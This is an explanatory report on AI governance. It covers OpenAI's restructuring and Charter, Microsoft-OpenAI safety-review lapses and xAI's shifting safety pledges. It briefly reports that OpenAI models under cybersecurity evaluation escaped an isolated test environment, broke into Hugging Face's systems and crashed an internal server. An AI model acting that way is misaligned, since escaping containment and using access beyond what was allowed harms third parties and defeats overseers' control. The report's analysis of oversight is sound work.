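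On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing:

| Shareholder | Share of OpenAI Group | Directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | All |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | None |
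| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | None |

The Foundation owns slightly less of the company than Microsoft does. Its control comes from Class N shares, a special class that alone carries the right to appoint directors. Its 26% stake is a financial asset, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion. The Foundation will receive a significant number of extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

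In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, presents the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the company's success will pay for the Foundation's charitable work. But the stake also gives the Foundation a very large financial interest in the growth of a company it may need to slow down.

### The 2018 Charter

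OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, before the for-profit subsidiary existed, so the promises in it came from the nonprofit. The Charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first). It also contains an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, another project that shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

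In 2018 the nonprofit employed the researchers and could have kept this promise by itself. Today OpenAI Group has the researchers and the computers, so only it can stop competing. Both bodies now present the Charter as a guide to their shared mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, OpenAI Group will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". This clearly obliges the company to keep the document online, but it is much less clear whether it obliges the company to help a rival, because the Charter leaves the specifics to agreements that nobody has yet written.

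OpenAI has since made its position less clear. In April 2026 Altman published new Principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more personal and more political than the Charter. They leave out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website and still contains the promise, and omitting a promise from a newer document does not by itself withdraw it. A rival laboratory that invoked the promise would not know which document OpenAI's managers follow.

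### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, who chaired it. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the authority to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and received almost no warning.

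Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend Microsoft offered him and Altman jobs and said it would hire any colleagues who wanted to follow. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman agreed to return late on 21 November. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, lost their seats. Sutskever also left the board.

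According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The Charter gives that view some support, since it counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it. But employees stood to lose their jobs, and a planned sale of staff shares valued the business at $86 billion. They could also continue their work at Microsoft almost at once, because it already had rights to OpenAI's models and supplied its computers. The board had full legal control of the organisation, but nearly all the staff could have left within five days.

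A better-prepared board might have held out. The directors gave staff only a vague reason and had no successor the staff would accept. Even so, the 2025 restructuring left the weakness in place, because staff can still leave if the Foundation dismisses the company's directors.

### The computing power promised to the safety team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise was unusual because the organisation as a whole made it to one of its parts.

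Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to the 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

The promise was loosely worded. It covered the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the allocation over the four years. In early 2024, its leaders could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, but they could no longer argue this once they dissolved the team in its first year.

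In August 2024 Altman described the commitment differently, as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. Unlike the original promise, this version has no named recipient that would know if OpenAI fell short, and OpenAI decides which work counts as safety. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) calls the successor to the superalignment team.

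OpenAI had full authority to make the 2023 promise, and its own executives controlled the chips. But a team is not a legal person, so it cannot sue its employer. A researcher who took the job because of the announcement might have a claim, but would find it hard to prove the required personal loss. In practice the team could only complain or leave. A threat by seven hundred employees to resign had brought back the chief executive within days, but the superalignment team was far too small to apply similar pressure.

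### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years according to AP, or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, when he owned a competitor, xAI. He said Altman and Brockman had committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and had then turned it into a money-making business behind his back.

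OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he had sued because he could not have sole control. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in early 2018 Musk had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. The proposal makes it harder to believe that he regarded any for-profit arm as a betrayal, but it does not settle the matter, because someone can propose changing an agreement without allowing the other side to change it alone.

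Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must then use the property for that purpose. This theory suited Musk's case better than a contract claim would have, because OpenAI Group did not exist when the founders made their statements. A company cannot ratify a promise made before it existed, though it can adopt one. But trust obligations can follow the property, so someone who receives trust assets knowing about the trust generally has to respect it. Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits* lists both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC among the defendants on the verdict form.

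Musk also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. He also asked for Altman to be removed from the board.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His claims were on time only if the alleged harm occurred after a cut-off date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, and the jury found that it had occurred earlier. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. Under the instructions on the verdict form, jurors skipped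 the remaining questions on any claim they found to be late, so they never considered whether a trust existed or whether anyone had broken it. The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or whether such a promise would bind the later company.

The verdict also shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce such a promise. OpenAI changed in stages over ten years, and at each stage it maintained that the nonprofit was still in control. A donor who sues early has little evidence of a breach, but one who waits for strong evidence may miss the deadline for suing.

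Musk said the next day that he would appeal, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He could not do so immediately. Antitrust claims by Musk and xAI, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, were still before the same court, and a party normally has to wait until a whole case is over. He asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August 2026 she had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). (xAI did file an appeal against OpenAI that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

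An appeal would also be difficult because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding on timing. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that in July she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. If the two sides settle everything, no court may ever rule on what the founders promised.

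### The agreements with two attorneys general

A charity has no owners who can complain when it abandons its purpose, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Other outsiders can do little more than lobby these officials. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) dismissed the petition as full of "serious misconceptions".

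The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the October 2025 restructuring in exchange for commitments. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings secured commitments from the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as a condition of issuing a Statement of No Objection to its plan. In California, Bonta entered into a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, Inc. The memorandum uses "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but it lists only the nonprofit and the attorney general as parties, not OpenAI Group.

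Renny Hwang signed the memorandum for the nonprofit, although Hwang was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the for-profit companies that the nonprofit controls. The signatories stated in the memorandum that they had authority to bind their parties. That statement could not itself give Hwang authority, but the nonprofit later completed the restructuring that the memorandum allowed. It has therefore very probably ratified the deal, even if Hwang lacked authority to sign.

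Since OpenAI Group is not a party, its obligations have to come from somewhere else. For the most important terms, they come from the company's own legal documents or from its contracts with the Foundation:

| Term | What binds OpenAI Group to it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation's Class N shares |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | The company's certificate of incorporation |
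| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests | The company's certificate of incorporation |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt releases | A contract between the company and the Foundation |
| The company gives the Foundation staff, research and models that it reasonably needs, free of charge | A contract that the company cannot end without the Foundation's consent |
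| The company publishes the Charter, and a report on its progress at least once a year | Only the Foundation's control over the company |

A company's certificate of incorporation is its founding legal document and binds every director, including those who join years later and have never heard of the memorandum. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the part that sets out its mission. The founders' statements to Musk did not bind the company in this way, so he had to persuade a court that his donations had created a trust and that the trust had survived two changes of structure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the rule on safety decisions the most important concession.

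The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for delays.

If the Foundation breaks the memorandum, California's attorney general can take the Foundation to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Users, employees and donors have no role in this. Because the memorandum binds only the Foundation, a court enforcing it would most naturally order the Foundation to use its powers over the company.

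The agreement does not guarantee that the Foundation will keep those powers. The Foundation has control only while it holds the Class N shares, and the California Attorney General accepted that the Foundation's board can decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. The attorney general can use that time to go to court but has no veto. In May 2025 OpenAI publicly gave an assurance that nonprofit control "will not change", but it accepted no commitment that strong in the memorandum. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and new investors may well press for a weaker Foundation.

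### How the Foundation uses its control

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, filled that place on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment. To overrule the company, he and Kolter would need at least four of the other nine directors to vote against a decision those nine had probably just made on the company's board.

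This should matter less for safety decisions, because directors in either role are allowed to consider only the mission. But much depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", and OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of that phrase nor the contract that gives the committee its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI treats such contracts as ordinary business, the directors may consider shareholders' interests when approving them.

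OpenAI's promises faced a serious test in July 2026, when the company disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

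Not For Private Gain cites the incident among its reasons for rating OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the rule concerns what directors take into account, and nothing public shows that any director put profit first or even knew about the problem in June. Staff well below board level seem to have decided to carry on. A rule in the certificate of incorporation affects what they do only if the directors turn it into instructions and check whether staff follow them.

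The committee does not seem well equipped to find out. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the company employs the safety researchers, which is true. Under the agreements, however, the Foundation has the final say on safety. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but the committee will have to rely largely on the company's staff to tell it what happened.

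## The safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model that OpenAI wants to release, but Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models in its Bing search engine and Copilot assistants, and sells access to them through its cloud service. A rule that only OpenAI adopts does not bind Microsoft's engineers, so the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review certain models before release. Microsoft has twice made a model available to the public without a required review, in India in 2022 and from Beijing in 2024. In a third case, OpenAI's former chief technology officer testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her a model was exempt from review.

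### How the board worked on paper

Microsoft described the board in a statement of its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. They had also agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was to go to the board for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Because it covers downstream deployment, the rule also applies when Microsoft builds a finished OpenAI model into a product.

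For each review, staff wrote up how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including by having people try to make it misbehave. Microsoft then reviewed the model on its own inside the finished product, where engineers can add safeguards such as content filters.

In describing the board, Microsoft did not say whether either company could veto a release or how they would settle a disagreement. Microsoft was well placed to go ahead alone, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft had rights to use those models. OpenAI could object, and perhaps invoke its contract, but Microsoft's engineers ran Bing. The board's decisions could bind those engineers only if they submitted their models and waited for an answer.

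### GPT-4 in Bing in India

The public first heard of the India test in February 2023, just after Microsoft launched Bing Chat and users found it behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* drew attention to a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". The person who posted it found the chatbot rude, much as Bing Chat users did three months later. Microsoft had evidently been testing a chatbot on the Indian public, but outsiders did not yet know which model it used or whether anyone had reviewed it.

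In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller account to Roose (2024) of the New York Times. Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began the test without the board's approval, and that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

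Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this. He said that the India tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. (Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021, so the "predecessor" was presumably the same arrangement under an earlier name.) After the article appeared, Shaw said that Microsoft had looked further and now accepted that Bing had run a "small flight" in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. A flight is Microsoft's name for a trial of a feature on some of its users. The board had not reviewed this one beforehand but approved it later.

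By then other newspapers, including the NZ Herald, had reprinted the article with only the denial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also relied on the denial when it told readers not to expect any dramatic allegations. Outsiders could not check, and Microsoft confirmed the test only after looking at its records a second time. That suggests it had no readily available list of which models it had tried on which users, or that nobody consulted the list before Shaw spoke. The year before, Microsoft had told the UK government that GPT-4 had gone through the board, which was true of the launch but left out the India test.

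Shaw's second statement confirmed that the test went ahead without review, but it did not address Kokotajlo's more damaging claim that the board let Microsoft carry on afterwards. If he is right, the board either could not stop Microsoft or chose not to.

The board's late approval resembles ratification. An organisation can accept a contract late because the terms are the same whenever it agrees to them, but late approval works badly for a safety review, which is meant to find problems before users do.

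The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said that the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent. As models became more powerful, she said, OpenAI needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Under cross-examination she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

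The concession does not weaken her argument about precedent. If a team can skip the review whenever it thinks a model is harmless, the team decides whether the board checks its work.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had trouble finding out what the joint board was doing. Tasha McCauley, who left the nonprofit's board in November 2023, testified that its structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

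*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives two examples. Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had run the India test without approval. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors had legal control of OpenAI but relied on Altman for news of the joint board's decisions. If the joint board had reported to them directly, they could have spotted the discrepancy at once and would probably have heard about the India test much sooner.

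### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and alter it. The team took it down within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text and which Microsoft requires before publication. They also said they had not released a model for some months and did not know the current procedure.

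Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information in which an employee said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before the company published it. That rule is much wider than the one Microsoft had described to the UK government six months earlier, under which only models above an agreed threshold went to the joint board.

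Microsoft may have since widened the joint board's scope. But it seems more likely that the employee meant an internal Microsoft body of the same name, because Microsoft had little reason to let OpenAI decide which research models it could publish. In that case, the Beijing team bypassed Microsoft's own review, and OpenAI was not involved.

Several people who had downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it posted copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

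The researchers' mistake is easier to excuse than the India test. They broke a rule they said they did not know, admitted it in public and withdrew the model the same day. The Bing team used a partner's unreleased model, which was exactly the situation the joint board existed for, and Microsoft took about a year and a half to acknowledge it. It is unclear whether the engineers who ran the test knew they needed approval.

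The Beijing mistake was nevertheless much harder to undo. Bing ran on Microsoft's own servers, so the company could have ended the India test at any moment, and no user would have kept a copy of GPT-4. Once outsiders had the weights of WizardLM-2, Microsoft could not shut the model down. Microsoft turns on a content filter by default for the open-weight Llama 2 models it hosts on its own platform, but it cannot impose a filter on a copy running on someone else's computer.

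### Whether Microsoft's 2023 pledge covered WizardLM-2

Nine months before the WizardLM-2 release, Microsoft had made public promises about testing. Alongside the commitments that it and other AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, Microsoft (2023) issued 14 of its own. Several concern red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find out how it can go wrong. Microsoft made these promises in the name of the whole company, so they reach a research laboratory in Beijing as much as a product team in the United States. But they cover different systems:

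| What Microsoft promised | What the promise covers | Does it cover WizardLM-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, by red-teaming and systematic measurement | "Its AI systems" | Probably |
| Red-teaming before deployment by experts independent of the product team | "High-risk systems" | Probably not |
| Red-teaming before release by experts from outside Microsoft | "New and highly capable" foundation models that Microsoft trains itself | Probably not |
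| A safety plan before training starts | "Highly capable models" that Microsoft builds | Unclear |

The promise to use outside experts is the most demanding, and WizardLM-2 is a poor match for the models it covers. It applies to "highly capable" foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt for many uses. The Beijing team made WizardLM-2 by further training existing open-weight models, including one from the French company Mistral AI, so Microsoft had not trained the underlying foundation model. It is also debatable whether WizardLM-2 was "highly capable", because the promise sets no threshold, though its makers claimed it was among the most powerful open-source language models so far. Microsoft also seems to have had future models in mind, since it told the UK government that autumn that it was still building its capacity for outside red-teaming.

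The promise about "high-risk systems" also fits WizardLM-2 poorly. Microsoft explained it as a rule for applications that requires testers to be independent of the team building the product, but WizardLM-2 was a set of weights with no product built around it.

The remaining promise is the general one to test "its AI systems" before release. Microsoft arguably broke it, since a published language model is an AI system on any ordinary reading and a toxicity test is a form of systematic measurement. However, Microsoft did not commit to any particular test. The researchers said they had missed one item on a list, and if they had completed the others, Microsoft could answer that it had tested the model. Microsoft's internal rule was stricter than its public promises because it specified the toxicity test.

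The pledge came too late to apply to the India test and would have added little even if it had come earlier. For OpenAI models offered through its cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI makes available. A trial in Bing would have needed independent red-teaming only if Microsoft had classed the chatbot as high-risk.

### Who may grant an exemption

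On 6 May 2026 the jury in Musk's case watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). She sent the model to the board anyway.

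Murati gave this evidence under oath, but she now runs a competing AI company, and the two men's accounts could also have differed because of a misunderstanding. The jury never had to decide, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put a harsher version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. If Molo meant the model that Murati described, the assumption that it had no safety review conflicts with her testimony that she had it reviewed, but Schizer's objection to the false statement would still apply.

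OpenAI could have had an honest case for an exemption. If the model was GPT-4 Turbo, it was a new version of a model the board had already seen, and a lawyer might reasonably have asked whether it counted as a new release under the agreed thresholds. But whoever answers that question decides whether the review happens. If OpenAI's lawyers could answer it alone, they could keep a model from the board OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and Microsoft might not learn that the question had come up.

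Murati's account also suggests that an exemption could pass by word of mouth. Altman said the lawyers had decided to exempt the model, but his saying so could not show that they had, just as an agent cannot acquire authority by claiming to have it. Murati checked with the general counsel, who was supposed to have made the decision. As chief technology officer, she was senior enough to question Altman's word and go to the general counsel directly. An engineer several levels down, with a launch date approaching, would probably have accepted the chief executive's statement.

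### Release controls and the board today

Controlling access to the model would have stopped the India test. Microsoft could have configured Bing's servers to reject any unreleased OpenAI model unless the joint board had issued an approval code for it. The companies would also have needed to agree that a trial on even a few users counts as a deployment, because a team running a "small flight" may not think of it as one. Another written rule would have done less, since Microsoft's engineers already had the model and could run it whether or not they had read the rule.

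For WizardLM-2, Microsoft needed to control who could publish. A release office could hold the passwords to the company's accounts on sites such as Hugging Face and upload a model only once all the required test results were on file. The Beijing team had overlooked a step, and this check would have caught it. A determined researcher could still leak the weights from a personal account.

Whoever has the power to exempt a model from review should send the exemption to the board in writing, with reasons, where both companies can read it. Until that happens, staff should treat the model as subject to review. Under this rule, staff would still have treated the model as subject to review after Altman's remark to Murati, whether he was lying or mistaken.

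These controls take time, and a company that runs many small trials of its search engine cannot hold a full review for each one. The joint board's thresholds already offered a way to limit this burden by reserving review for the most capable models. Open-weight releases should get a separate check even below the thresholds, because the company cannot recall the weights after release.

OpenAI has since built its own review process. Under rules from December 2023, an internal safety advisory group sends recommendations to Altman and the directors. The company's leaders decide whether to release a model, and the directors can reverse that decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. In September 2024, the directors' Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay launches, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent”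 safety board* reported. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), both groups still help review models. Both belong to OpenAI, and it is unclear whether the joint board with Microsoft still reviews anything alongside them.

Microsoft still releases OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*, reports that around the start of September 2026 Microsoft launched GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, in Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI. OpenAI's committee can delay a launch by OpenAI. If the joint board has lapsed and Microsoft again tries out a model that OpenAI has not finished reviewing, only Microsoft's own reviewers could stop it.

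## xAI's safety pledges after its merger into SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Over the next three years, xAI signed an international safety pledge, published a risk framework and joined part of a European code of practice. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX itself had made none of these commitments. Musk signed a further pledge for xAI at the White House in September 2026, but by December officials were listing the company as SpaceX.

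### What xAI promised and when it delivered

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, lists xAI among the "organisations" that promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the companies also promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

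xAI met the deadline with a draft. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) published a framework that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. A week later it launched Grok 3, which the draft did not cover. xAI (2025) posted the draft again on 20 February with the same exemption and the same three months.

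xAI had not published a new version by 10 May, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Counted from the second posting, the deadline was 20 May, which xAI also missed. The final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the first deadline.

In the meantime xAI had launched Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing reports with Musk's view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, the launch did not breach the draft, because the draft exempted models already in development. In a data disclosure published that December, xAI (2025) put the start of Grok 4's training at about September 2024, before the draft came out. xAI could say it had kept the Seoul promise, since it had published a document on time, but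 the draft covered neither of the major models xAI launched in the six months before it had a final framework.

The August framework dropped the exemption and committed xAI to deploying a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. The limit is also very lenient, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The version dated 30 December 2025 kept the MASK limit and required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. These limits are weak, but an outsider could at least run MASK on Grok to check whether xAI was keeping to the first.

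The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains no numerical limits. In it, xAI (2026) makes evaluations "a precondition for release" and promises to proceed only if it judges a model's risks acceptable. Because xAI decides what is acceptable, outsiders will find it harder to detect a breach than under the earlier versions, even though the new wording sounds firmer.

The June version follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright chapter overreach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign any of it. The Act's transparency and copyright duties still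 apply to xAI, which must show another way that it meets them.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, like other chatbots, works under a system prompt, a set of instructions the company places ahead of every conversation. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction.

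On 14 May, four days after the missed deadline, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

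In agency law terms, xAI was denying that these employees had actual authority. That is a reasonable defence against the accusation that the company chose to make Grok say these things. It would be much weaker against a claim by someone the answers had harmed, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, even when the employer has forbidden it.

By xAI's own explanation, its management did not fully control the conduct it was making safety promises about. The December 2025 framework lists system prompts among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests, and xAI also uses a system prompt to instruct its models not to deceive users. An employee who can rewrite the prompt unnoticed can remove those safeguards too.

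The February incident showed xAI that one person could change the prompt, but the company did not promise a proper safeguard until after the second incident. Publishing the prompts was a good remedy because outsiders can now compare versions, although they have to trust that xAI is using the published text.

In July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed a software update rather than a disobedient employee. It said the update, to the software around the model, had exposed Grok to old instructions for about 16 hours. A rule against unapproved changes would not have prevented this, because a company can also break its promises through its engineers' routine changes.

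### Two changes of owner

xAI acquired X's parent company on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the fullest account of both deals. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and growing trouble with regulators after Grok spread sexualised images.

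SpaceX accounts for both deals as transactions between companies "under common control", because Musk controlled all of them. Before the deals, he could decide whether xAI kept its promises, and he still can. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. The deals did not put someone new in control who might not care about the pledges, which is the usual worry when a company is sold. They did change which companies Musk acts through, and that affects who is legally responsible.

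The effect of a sale on a company's promises depends on how the buyer structures it:

| Type of deal | Contracts | Legal liabilities | Voluntary pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase: the buyer acquires the company's shares | Stay with the company, though some let the other side withdraw if control changes | Stay with the company | Stay with the company, but the new owner can have it drop them |
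| Merger: one company absorbs another | Generally pass to the surviving company | Pass to the surviving company | Arguably pass too, but usually nobody can sue over them |
| Asset purchase: the buyer takes models, computers and staff, but not the company | Pass only if the buyer takes them over, often with the other side's consent | Mostly stay with the seller | Stay with the seller, which no longer controls the models |

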